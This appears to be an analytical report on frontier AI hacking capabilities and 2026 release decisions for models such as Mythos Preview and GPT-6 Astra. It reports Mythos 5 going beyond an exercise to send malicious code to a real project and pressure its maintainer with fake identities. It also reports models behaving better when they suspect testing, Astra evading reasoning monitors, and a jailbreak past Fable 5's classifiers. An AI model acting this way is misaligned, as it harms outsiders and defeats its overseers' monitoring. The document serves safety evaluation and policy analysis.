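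Both Astra models went beyond applying known techniques by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. This seems right for autonomy alone, because the models received a general goal and no help after that.

The result is less clear about whether the models could gain initial access, because a configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. They started roughly in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

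Other features of the test could have made it easier or harder than a real attack. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have, and ran without their usual safeguards.

#### Defended only in part

In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND also called for tests with active defenders. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded. The models' success therefore does not show that they could avoid detection, keep their access after defenders noticed them, or do serious damage before defenders shut them out.

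Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes cyber ranges in which one AI attacks while another repairs flaws and closes off routes. This is the kind of test that is missing, but Alias Robotics promotes its own defensive AI, and a weak attacker would make its defender look good. It would be better if an evaluator with no product to sell ran the strongest available models against both automated and human defenders.

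#### Solved at the first attempt

AISI expected the Zero Energy range to remain difficult for much longer, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol did not, so the range still separates it from the Astra models, although AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The range can't measure how much more the Astra models could do.

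Solving the range in all 12 attempts doesn't prove that a model is almost perfectly reliable. A model that solved it 78 percent of the time would succeed in all 12 attempts in about one of every 20 sets. Time and cost are more informative here than the number of successes, because AISI can still use them to compare models that solve the range every time. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost less than half as much per success.

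### Time horizons

A range that every new model solves can't be used to track progress over several years, and the ranges differ too much to combine their results. For example, AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Researchers therefore also use a *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a set success rate. METR developed the method for software engineering.

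Suppose a model succeeds at 95 percent of the tasks that take an expert ten minutes, 80 percent of those that take an hour, and 50 percent of those that take four hours. Its time horizon is one hour at 80 percent success and four hours at 50 percent. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take an expert, so the model itself might spend five minutes or all night on a four-hour task.

#### Three estimates of the trend

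In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied the method to hacking, using five sets of tasks, and found that the horizon was doubling about every five months. The best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people six minutes. Peters acknowledged in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that this was a rough first estimate, since models got a single try at each task and many of the human times were estimates.

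AISI requires a stricter success rate of 80 percent and gives models only 2.5 million tokens per task. Human experts were timed completing over a third of its tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for models released since late 2024.

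The revision greatly changes the projected horizon. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes if it doubled every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured models' time horizons at 50 percent success with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that these horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours.

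Three hours is 30 times the six minutes that Peters reported less than a year earlier. At a doubling time of five months, the horizon would grow only about fourfold in that period, so most of the difference probably comes from which tasks each study chose and how it ran them. The growth rates, which are similar, are safer to compare than the horizons themselves.

Horizons also depend heavily on the token budget. According to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave the model ten million tokens instead of two million for the tasks it had failed. An attacker with more money can also buy more tokens, so a horizon reported without its token budget is misleading.

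#### What saturation did to the estimates

AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit.

Researchers need tasks hard enough for a model to fail in order to estimate its horizon. If a model never fails at 12-hour tasks, the results would look the same whether it starts to fail at 15 hours or at 15 days. AISI found that both models had clearly beaten the 4.7-month trend, but its estimates of their horizons had very wide margins of error at the upper end. It could not tell whether their performance was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

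AISI introduced the token limit to make results comparable over time. The limit is now also needed to calculate a horizon, because models succeed too often without it. But it is one-fortieth of the token budget on the ranges, so the estimates understate what a determined attacker could get from a model.

The evidence for fast progress is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon. In the data from before Mythos Preview, removing any one model leaves AISI's estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software engineering imply 4.2 months over a similar period. The trend's implications for real attacks are less certain because AISI's tasks are self-contained. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can sustain a 12-hour attack on a network, where it would have to choose its own next task and deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

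### Ability and tendency

Every test so far measures what a model can do after an evaluator has given it a goal, not whether it will stay within the limits of the task. A less capable model might often go beyond its instructions, while one that can carry out an entire attack by itself might never do so.

AISI ran into this problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had internet access and no cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this, but it was not explicitly forbidden.

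In its October account of the incident, AISI (2026) separates containment from alignment. Containment matters because a test environment has to prevent harm however a model behaves. *Alignment* is whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. A score on a range measures neither, because it only records how far the agent got.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. But Mythos 5.1 had scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, so two models with similar ability can behave very differently, at least in tests.

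The newer Claude models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason. Astra usually reasoned that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Ability and tendency are also hard to separate completely. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have tried.

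Asking a model about its intentions is not enough to establish whether it will carry out an attack. In reconstructions of the incident, Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where it said, when researchers asked separately, that the attack would harm real people. In three of 25 runs, it continued even though the summary of its earlier work included an explicit instruction not to attack.

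Misuse thresholds are usually based on the assumption that a person wants to do harm, but nobody at AISI wanted to attack a software project. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October it had resumed most of its evaluations, with tighter control of internet access and monitoring during each run, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions are clearly necessary, but an agent that can't download the tools a real attacker would use may score below its true ability.

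## How evidence became decisions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, although the company's main safety policy did not require this. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days after announcing that the model met the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework. The evidence about the two models was similar. Both had found unknown vulnerabilities in heavily tested software and built working exploits for them.

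### Treating a model as High without proof

OpenAI first applied its High level for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had judged that the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short of High, but expected later models to cross the threshold soon. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that level.

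Under this rule, the company doesn't need proof that a model is dangerous before protecting against it. That makes sense when tests are weak, since a model that scores badly might do better with more time or better tools. But outsiders can mistake the precaution for a finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026), while the company's announcement described only a precaution.

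### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published most of the evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to.

Two comparisons with earlier models are more informative than the list of discoveries. In one, the researchers ran each model once from roughly 7,000 starting points in about 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 took control of none, and each caused a crash above the two mildest grades only once. Every model had the same code and number of runs, although a run may have used more computing power with Mythos Preview.

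The other comparison used known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the task into a standard test of 250 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But according to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests and risks, almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Even after the researchers removed those two and repeated the test, Mythos Preview had used only four different flaws in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The figure of 181 therefore measures how reliably the model succeeded, and is weak evidence of how many flaws it could exploit. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences.

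Evidence about uplift was much weaker. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This suggests that a beginner could do the same, but it is an anecdote about employees of an AI company, with no comparison group.

#### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had assessed the risks the policy does cover and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, so the policy alone would have allowed it to release the model.

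Its reasons came from what the researchers had seen in testing. Cheng and colleagues worried most about the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers eventually did, but they thought attackers might gain more in the short run if developers released such models carelessly. Giving defenders the model first would let them fix important software before similar models became widely available.

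This reasoning is a rough threat model. It includes a dangerous period and a way to reduce the damage, but leaves out which attackers would cause how much harm and when general release would become acceptable. A fixed test score would not have helped much, because Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking exercises that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic acknowledged that it was relying more and more on subjective judgement.

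In outside testing, an early version of Mythos Preview failed to find any new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. These results are good reasons to doubt that the model could have broken into a bank by itself, but they are a weaker case for releasing it, because skilled attackers could use its exploits and do the rest themselves.

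Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of nearly all of them. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published hashes so that the details could be checked later. Epoch AI's analysis of public benchmarks has since supported the claim about exploitation. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised a broader objection that more evidence about the model can't resolve: a private company was making such decisions with hardly any regulation.

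### Releasing the same ability with safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic describes the underlying model as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in recent testing, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in Windows.

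The new safeguards included *classifiers*, separate AI systems that checked for requests related to cybersecurity and a few other subjects and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Partners in Project Glasswing could use the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

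Anthropic therefore needed a different kind of evidence for the release, showing that users couldn't easily *jailbreak* the model (bypass its safeguards). It was most concerned about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. An external bug bounty found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* notes that Anthropic did not specify whether testers had found partial jailbreaks.

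Shortly before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards that general release would need. That statement is compatible with the release only if the safeguards were nearly finished when Anthropic made it. They may have been, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch.

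#### The government steps in

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and produce code showing how to exploit one of them.

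Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no uplift over tools they already had. This is a strong argument about that jailbreak, but it doesn't rule out that the same method could have unlocked something worse.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic also proposed rating future jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Such ratings would at least give companies and governments a shared basis for discussing future jailbreaks. The current public model, Fable 5.2, still sends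 many cyber requests to weaker models.

### The case for calling Astra Critical

OpenAI had a formal threshold to apply. On 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met that level.

Meeting either of two clauses is enough to satisfy the Critical definition. The first concerns zero-day exploits built without human help in many hardened critical systems, and the second concerns new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence but doesn't match each result to a clause, so the table does that.

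| Evidence | Clause it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on ExploitBench | First, for building exploits | The flaws were known, and the model may have remembered some of them |
| 39% on 20 recent flaws | First, for building exploits | The flaws were still known, and all in one program |
| Two zero-days found and used during that test | First, for both finding and exploiting | Whether Astra could do this in many systems |
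| Working attack on a hardened browser | Nearly all of the first, for one system | How many other systems would fall |
| Full control of a hardened operating system | Nearly all of the first, for one system | Astra started with an ordinary user's access |
| Success on nine of Irregular's ten attack scenarios | Second | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets |

#### Memory and fresh tests

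The perfect ExploitBench score was less useful than it looks because of *contamination*, meaning that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI describes one clear case in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one. The benchmark counted this as full control of the program.

OpenAI built the newer test for this reason, and Astra scored 39 percent on it. The test uses 20 flaws that all became public after Astra's training cutoff, so Astra could not have learned the published details in training.

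Anthropic had faced the same problem in April. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days partly because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. Finding one is therefore excellent evidence of real skill, but zero-days are a poor way to compare models over time because each discovery happens only once. A fresh set of known flaws is easier to score, but it has to be replaced often because later models may see those flaws in training. With only 20 flaws in the set, each one also changes the score by five percentage points.

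Another OpenAI test combines some advantages of both. It gives models 22 exercises based on real software, and all but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. But OpenAI doesn't rely on this software as its main protection, so these successes are weaker evidence of what the models can do against hardened systems.

#### The expert-led tests

In the tests that most closely matched the first clause, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. These limits are stricter than those in most AI-assisted security work, where a human expert usually chooses what to examine and stops the model from wasting time.

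Astra built a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt the attack. Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. It also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

The human request to adapt the browser attack contained no technical help, so it hardly weakens the case that Astra can do such research alone. But an expert had to notice that the first success was against an easier target than intended.

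#### What was left to judgement

OpenAI had to decide what counted as "many" systems. Its expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, which would not ordinarily count as many. Irregular's tests add zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Together, the two sets of tests make a reasonable case for "many" if enough of the targets were hardened and critical.

Irregular's results make that harder to accept. In its test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One of its browser tests, for example, had the sandbox turned off. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have tested different targets or used different standards for "hardened". Outsiders can't tell which,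 because OpenAI withheld the names and settings of its targets to protect their users.

OpenAI also summarised the threshold more loosely than it defined it. The summary has "well-protected systems" where the definition requires hardened, real-world critical systems, and leaves out the requirement to build exploits of all severity levels. OpenAI probably only meant to make the definition easier to read, but a model could meet the summary without meeting the definition.

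On the evidence published by early September, OpenAI was clearly right that it could not rule out Astra meeting the Critical threshold. Its stronger conclusion, that Astra did meet it, required a fairly generous reading of the threshold's first clause. AISI's later tests on the Zero Energy range gave better support for the second clause. Calling a model Critical too early is also safer than doing so too late, as long as the label leads to stronger safeguards.

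### From Critical to release in two days

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, although in December 2025 Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. Like other capability thresholds, Critical requires stronger safeguards but does not ban release. At Critical, OpenAI requires those safeguards during development too.

OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened them. It is hard to tell how much of this delay came from the threshold, because some of it followed an earlier incident. During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards and held back one large training run until 28 August.

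The evidence for the safeguards included a set of jailbreak attempts, of which Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI had other protections, including classifiers and stricter limits for risky accounts. It also restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first.

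OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour, but this protection had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when researchers tell it to. OpenAI still concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gave no figure for how much risk would have been too much.

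### If the companies had swapped rules

Under OpenAI's definition, there would have been a strong case in April for rating Mythos Preview Critical. It had found zero-days in every major operating system and browser, which is closer to the "many" in that definition than the two targets in OpenAI's expert tests. Astra would not have crossed a cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy, because the policy didn't have one.

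The wait was shorter under the formal threshold. The public waited nine weeks for a model of Mythos Preview's class, but less than four weeks for Astra after OpenAI's August warning. Astra was probably easier to release partly because OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High.

Both companies concluded from discovery and exploitation results that they had a problem, but the results did not determine how they responded. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its view about who would benefit first. The thousands of vulnerabilities could instead have been a reason to give the model to every software maintainer at once, so that they could fix their code. A perfect ExploitBench score does not come with a release rule, and OpenAI took its rule from the framework.

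### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI and Anthropic chose most of the tests, ran them and decided what the results meant. Between models, OpenAI also retired the two tests it had used to assess the High level, because scores were near the maximum, and slightly changed how it scored ExploitBench, which raised the results a little. OpenAI disclosed both changes and had good reasons for them, but they make it harder for outsiders to compare one decision with the next.

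A company can also choose which results to emphasise. Socket complained that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. OpenAI had included these tests in the much longer system card. Six days after the release, it added to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

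The companies' best defense is that they let outsiders test the models and published results that weakened their own case. OpenAI's system card includes Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets, and Anthropic's includes Mythos Preview's failure in the patched sandbox. Both companies also reached conclusions that restricted their own products. That is some reason to trust them, although claiming that a model is dangerously capable is also good publicity.

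The conflict of interest is greater when a company decides that its safeguards are good enough, because that decision lets it sell the model. Outsiders have checked some of this work. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. But neither Irregular nor AISI could have stopped a release. The US government could, and it stopped one for nearly three weeks. Anthropic objected to how the government used that power, but supported a legal process that would let it block unsafe releases on technical grounds.

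## Effects on attackers and defenders

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it believed defenders with a head start would fix important flaws before attackers could use them. Software companies have paid bug hunters for decades for much the same reason. Attackers can't use a flaw that a defender has found and fixed, so finding more flaws seems to make people safer.

Finding vulnerabilities helps defenders only under certain conditions. The supply of flaws has to be limited, or attackers will simply use another one. Attackers have to be reasonably likely to find the same flaw, or fixing it prevents nothing. Somebody has to write the fix, and people have to install it. A vulnerability count doesn't measure any of these conditions, and a capability threshold describes what a model can do without showing whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

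### How quickly the supply runs down

Suppose a state hacking unit has ten exploits for a web server, each using a different flaw, and a new tool finds a random 200 of the server's flaws. If the server has 2,000 flaws in total, fixing those 200 will disable about one of the unit's exploits. If it has only 220, fixing them will disable about nine, with a better than one-in-three chance of disabling all ten. The value of the fixes therefore depends on the total number of flaws, which nobody knows for ordinary software.

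If the supply of undiscovered flaws is running down, people should find fewer new ones each year in a version of a program that no longer changes. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla looked for this decline in a US government database. Four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, showed no clear decline. Pooled data on 1,391 flaws from many programs suggested that half of a program's flaws come to light in about 2.5 years. That estimate was probably too short, because many of the programs were too new to have any old flaws.

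The database was also unreliable about when each flaw first appeared. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), got better dates by searching the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Of the flaws already present in a version from May 1998, people reported 58 in the first half of the next 7.5 years and 28 in the second. According to the best-fitting statistical model, the pace slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42, and about 40 of the original flaws remained.

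This is fairly good evidence of depletion in one carefully maintained system. But Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were searching, and reports would also have fallen if bug hunters had lost interest in old code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable over time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure.

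Any estimate of the remaining flaws assumes that people will keep searching in roughly the same way. A better search method can find many more flaws even when few seem to be left. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's models found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The flaw dates from about 2003, so it was not among those Ozment and Schechter were following, but a careful team had missed it for two decades.

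New code also adds to the supply of vulnerabilities. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities more than 10 percent of the time. Encouragingly, OpenAI found three flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that Google fixed within days of their introduction. If maintainers can check new code this quickly, they may be able to reduce the supply even as programs grow.

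### Whether attackers would find the same flaws

Publishing a flaw has a cost, because attackers learn about it and can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. If the finder keeps quiet, those attacks happen only if someone else discovers the flaw. Rescorla concluded that disclosure reduces the cost of attacks only if

*p* × (*S* + *A*) > *A*

where *p* is the chance that an attacker independently finds the flaw, *S* is the cost of secret attacks before the public learns of it, and *A* is the cost of attacks afterwards. Two invented cases show how much depends on *A*.

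| | Hospital devices that staff rarely update | Browser that updates itself |
|---|---|---|
| Secret attacks (*S*) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Attacks after publication (*A*) | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Disclosure reduces the cost if *p* is above | 83% | 5% |

Rescorla thought *p* was very small, and so doubted that disclosure was worthwhile. Ozment replied with evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws from 2002 to 2004, and at least 14 of these, or 7.7 percent, had two or three independent finders. Ozment suggests that such overlaps occur because bug hunters use similar tools, concentrate on the same security-critical parts of a program, and rush to look for any newly discovered type of flaw.

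Two larger studies in 2017 gave quite different rates. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, studied 207 zero-days for which a private research group had exploits. According to joint conference slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws per year, and a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. The rate depends heavily on the period. According to CyberScoop, it was 0.87 percent after 90 days and 40 percent after 14 years.

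*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. Of these, 12.7 percent had been reported by more than one finder. The rate was 21.9 percent for Android and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, whose records were incomplete. For example, the OpenSSL records list only one finder for Heartbleed, although two groups found it within days of each other.

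The rates differ mainly because the studies measured different overlaps. RAND measured how often flaws in one group's secret collection became public. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two finders, including Google's own fuzzer, both reported before it became public. Many of those finders were looking at the same popular products at the same time. The RAND flaws, which skilled people had turned into exploits, may also have been harder to find.

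Neither study measured how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders, because attackers don't report what they find. If two governments secretly held the same flaw, neither study would have counted it. The true overlap is therefore probably higher than the published rates for similar software.

Even so, how quickly people install fixes matters more here than which study is right. RAND's 40 percent after 14 years is well below the 83 percent needed in the hospital example, but its 5.7 percent after one year is enough in the browser example.

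#### Duplicates in the age of AI

AI systems have probably made rediscovery more common. People who run the same few models on the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws, much as people who shared a fuzzer did. Of the XBOW reports that companies had decided on in 2025, 23 percent were duplicates. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier rates, because the XBOW reports concerned websites, where thousands of bounty hunters look for similar mistakes.

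A more striking case comes from Pwn2Own, a contest in which teams win prizes for breaking into up-to-date software. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox during safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before the 2026 Berlin contest. According to OpenAI, five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew because of the patch. The obvious explanation is that several teams had been relying on the same flaw. If so, a single fix disabled attacks that several skilled teams had prepared separately, which supports the case for finding flaws.

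OpenAI has an interest in telling this story, and one contest can't establish how often flaws are rediscovered. But if rediscovery is becoming more common, keeping a flaw secret is a worse choice than it was when Rescorla wrote, because someone else is more likely to find it soon.

### Writing patches and installing them

Large companies seem able to write patches at roughly the new pace. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

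Open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers. Maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by November. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme tries to avoid adding to their work by having engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every finding and help write the fixes. In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed code changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The firm had cleared dozens of engineers' schedules to do this, so turning AI findings into fixes still takes a lot of labour.

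Teams from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge have also kept working on real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They have had much less success reaching critical infrastructure operators. Theori, one of the teams, had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some operators thought their human security teams were enough, and others couldn't get the necessary permissions. Many run customised equipment that makes patches hard to test or impossible to install.

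A published patch can leave such operators worse off, at least for a while. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, and they are getting faster at turning what they learn into a working exploit. Thieves took days to start using Heartbleed in 2014, whereas Axios reported that the Mythos model wrote an exploit for a published Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

If a hospital installs each fix 60 days after its release and attackers take 30 days from the release to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 30 days. If a model lets attackers build the exploit in one day, the exposure grows to 59 days, even though the flaw, the patch and the hospital's habits haven't changed. Installing fixes within a week would reduce it to at most six days.

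The time it takes to write the patch adds to this. Microsoft took between 43 and 758 days from the first known report to patch the 14 flaws in Ozment's study that had several finders, with a median of about 110. Flaws that stay unpatched longer are more likely to be found a second time, so most patches were probably quicker. A secret flaw is much less dangerous than a published one, but a long wait is risky because someone else may find the flaw.

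CSIS expects AI to strengthen defence eventually, but warns that during the transition attackers could move faster than defenders' existing procedures can handle. The best results for AI-based monitoring and repair still come mostly from controlled tests and pilot projects. Small utilities and hospitals are likely to adopt these tools last, so they may face better-equipped attackers for years before they benefit much.

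### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026

Industry-wide figures give some idea of how these effects balance out. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI and reports that the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

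If the share of discovered flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent while discoveries rise from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited rises from 700 to 1,400. Security teams then have about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with. If the additional discoveries made no difference to attackers, the number exploited would stay at about 700 and the share would fall to 0.7 percent.

Several things could explain why it didn't fall. AI may be helping attackers build exploits, or the longer list may give them more usable flaws to choose from. Security companies may also have become better at noticing attacks. The figure could still rise, because attackers have had only a few weeks to use flaws recorded in the autumn.

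Flaws found by defenders may be less likely to be used in attacks. At the industry-wide rate, attackers would have used about six of the vulnerabilities that VulnCheck linked to Anthropic, but they had used only two. This is evidence that finding flaws privately and fixing them before publication helps prevent attacks, but it is weak because the numbers are small and many of these flaws were new.

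Publication has led to no known attacks for nearly 99 percent of recorded flaws, so telling attackers about a typical flaw may do almost no harm. This weakens Rescorla's case against disclosure. It also weakens the case for finding as many flaws as possible, because attackers would probably never have used most of them. The benefit comes from a small minority of fixes, and defenders seldom know in advance which ones.

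Counts of exploited flaws are also a poor measure of harm. Attackers might use one flaw in a popular email server against 10,000 companies, but 500 flaws in obscure programs against only a few dozen. If the number of exploited flaws doubled, there could be more victims, or about the same number attacked in more varied ways.

### AI in real attacks

Reports of real attacks show that people are willing to use AI for harm, which no capability test can establish. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, summarised several such reports for a US congressional subcommittee in June. According to his *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at many stages of their attacks, from studying targets to stealing data. In autumn 2025, one attacker built malware that used general-purpose models to write malicious functions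 as it needed them. Fairly unskilled criminals had also made money with AI, in some cases by selling ransomware that a model had written.

CSIS adds that sophisticated attackers have coordinated AI agents that carried out attacks partly or wholly on their own, as Anthropic reported in November 2025. The involvement of state-linked groups supports the criticism that most cyber thresholds focus too narrowly on unskilled attackers.

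Some of these incidents took place before February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity. They don't necessarily show that OpenAI had rated its earlier models too low. The High level requires a model to remove a bottleneck, and a model can help with an attack without doing that. The attackers may also have been using other companies' models. An incident would be much stronger evidence of a mistake if attackers used a model to do something that its developer had concluded it couldn't do.

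A lack of disasters doesn't prove that the ratings were right. Safeguards may have stopped some attackers, others may not have tried yet, and some successful intrusions may still be undetected.

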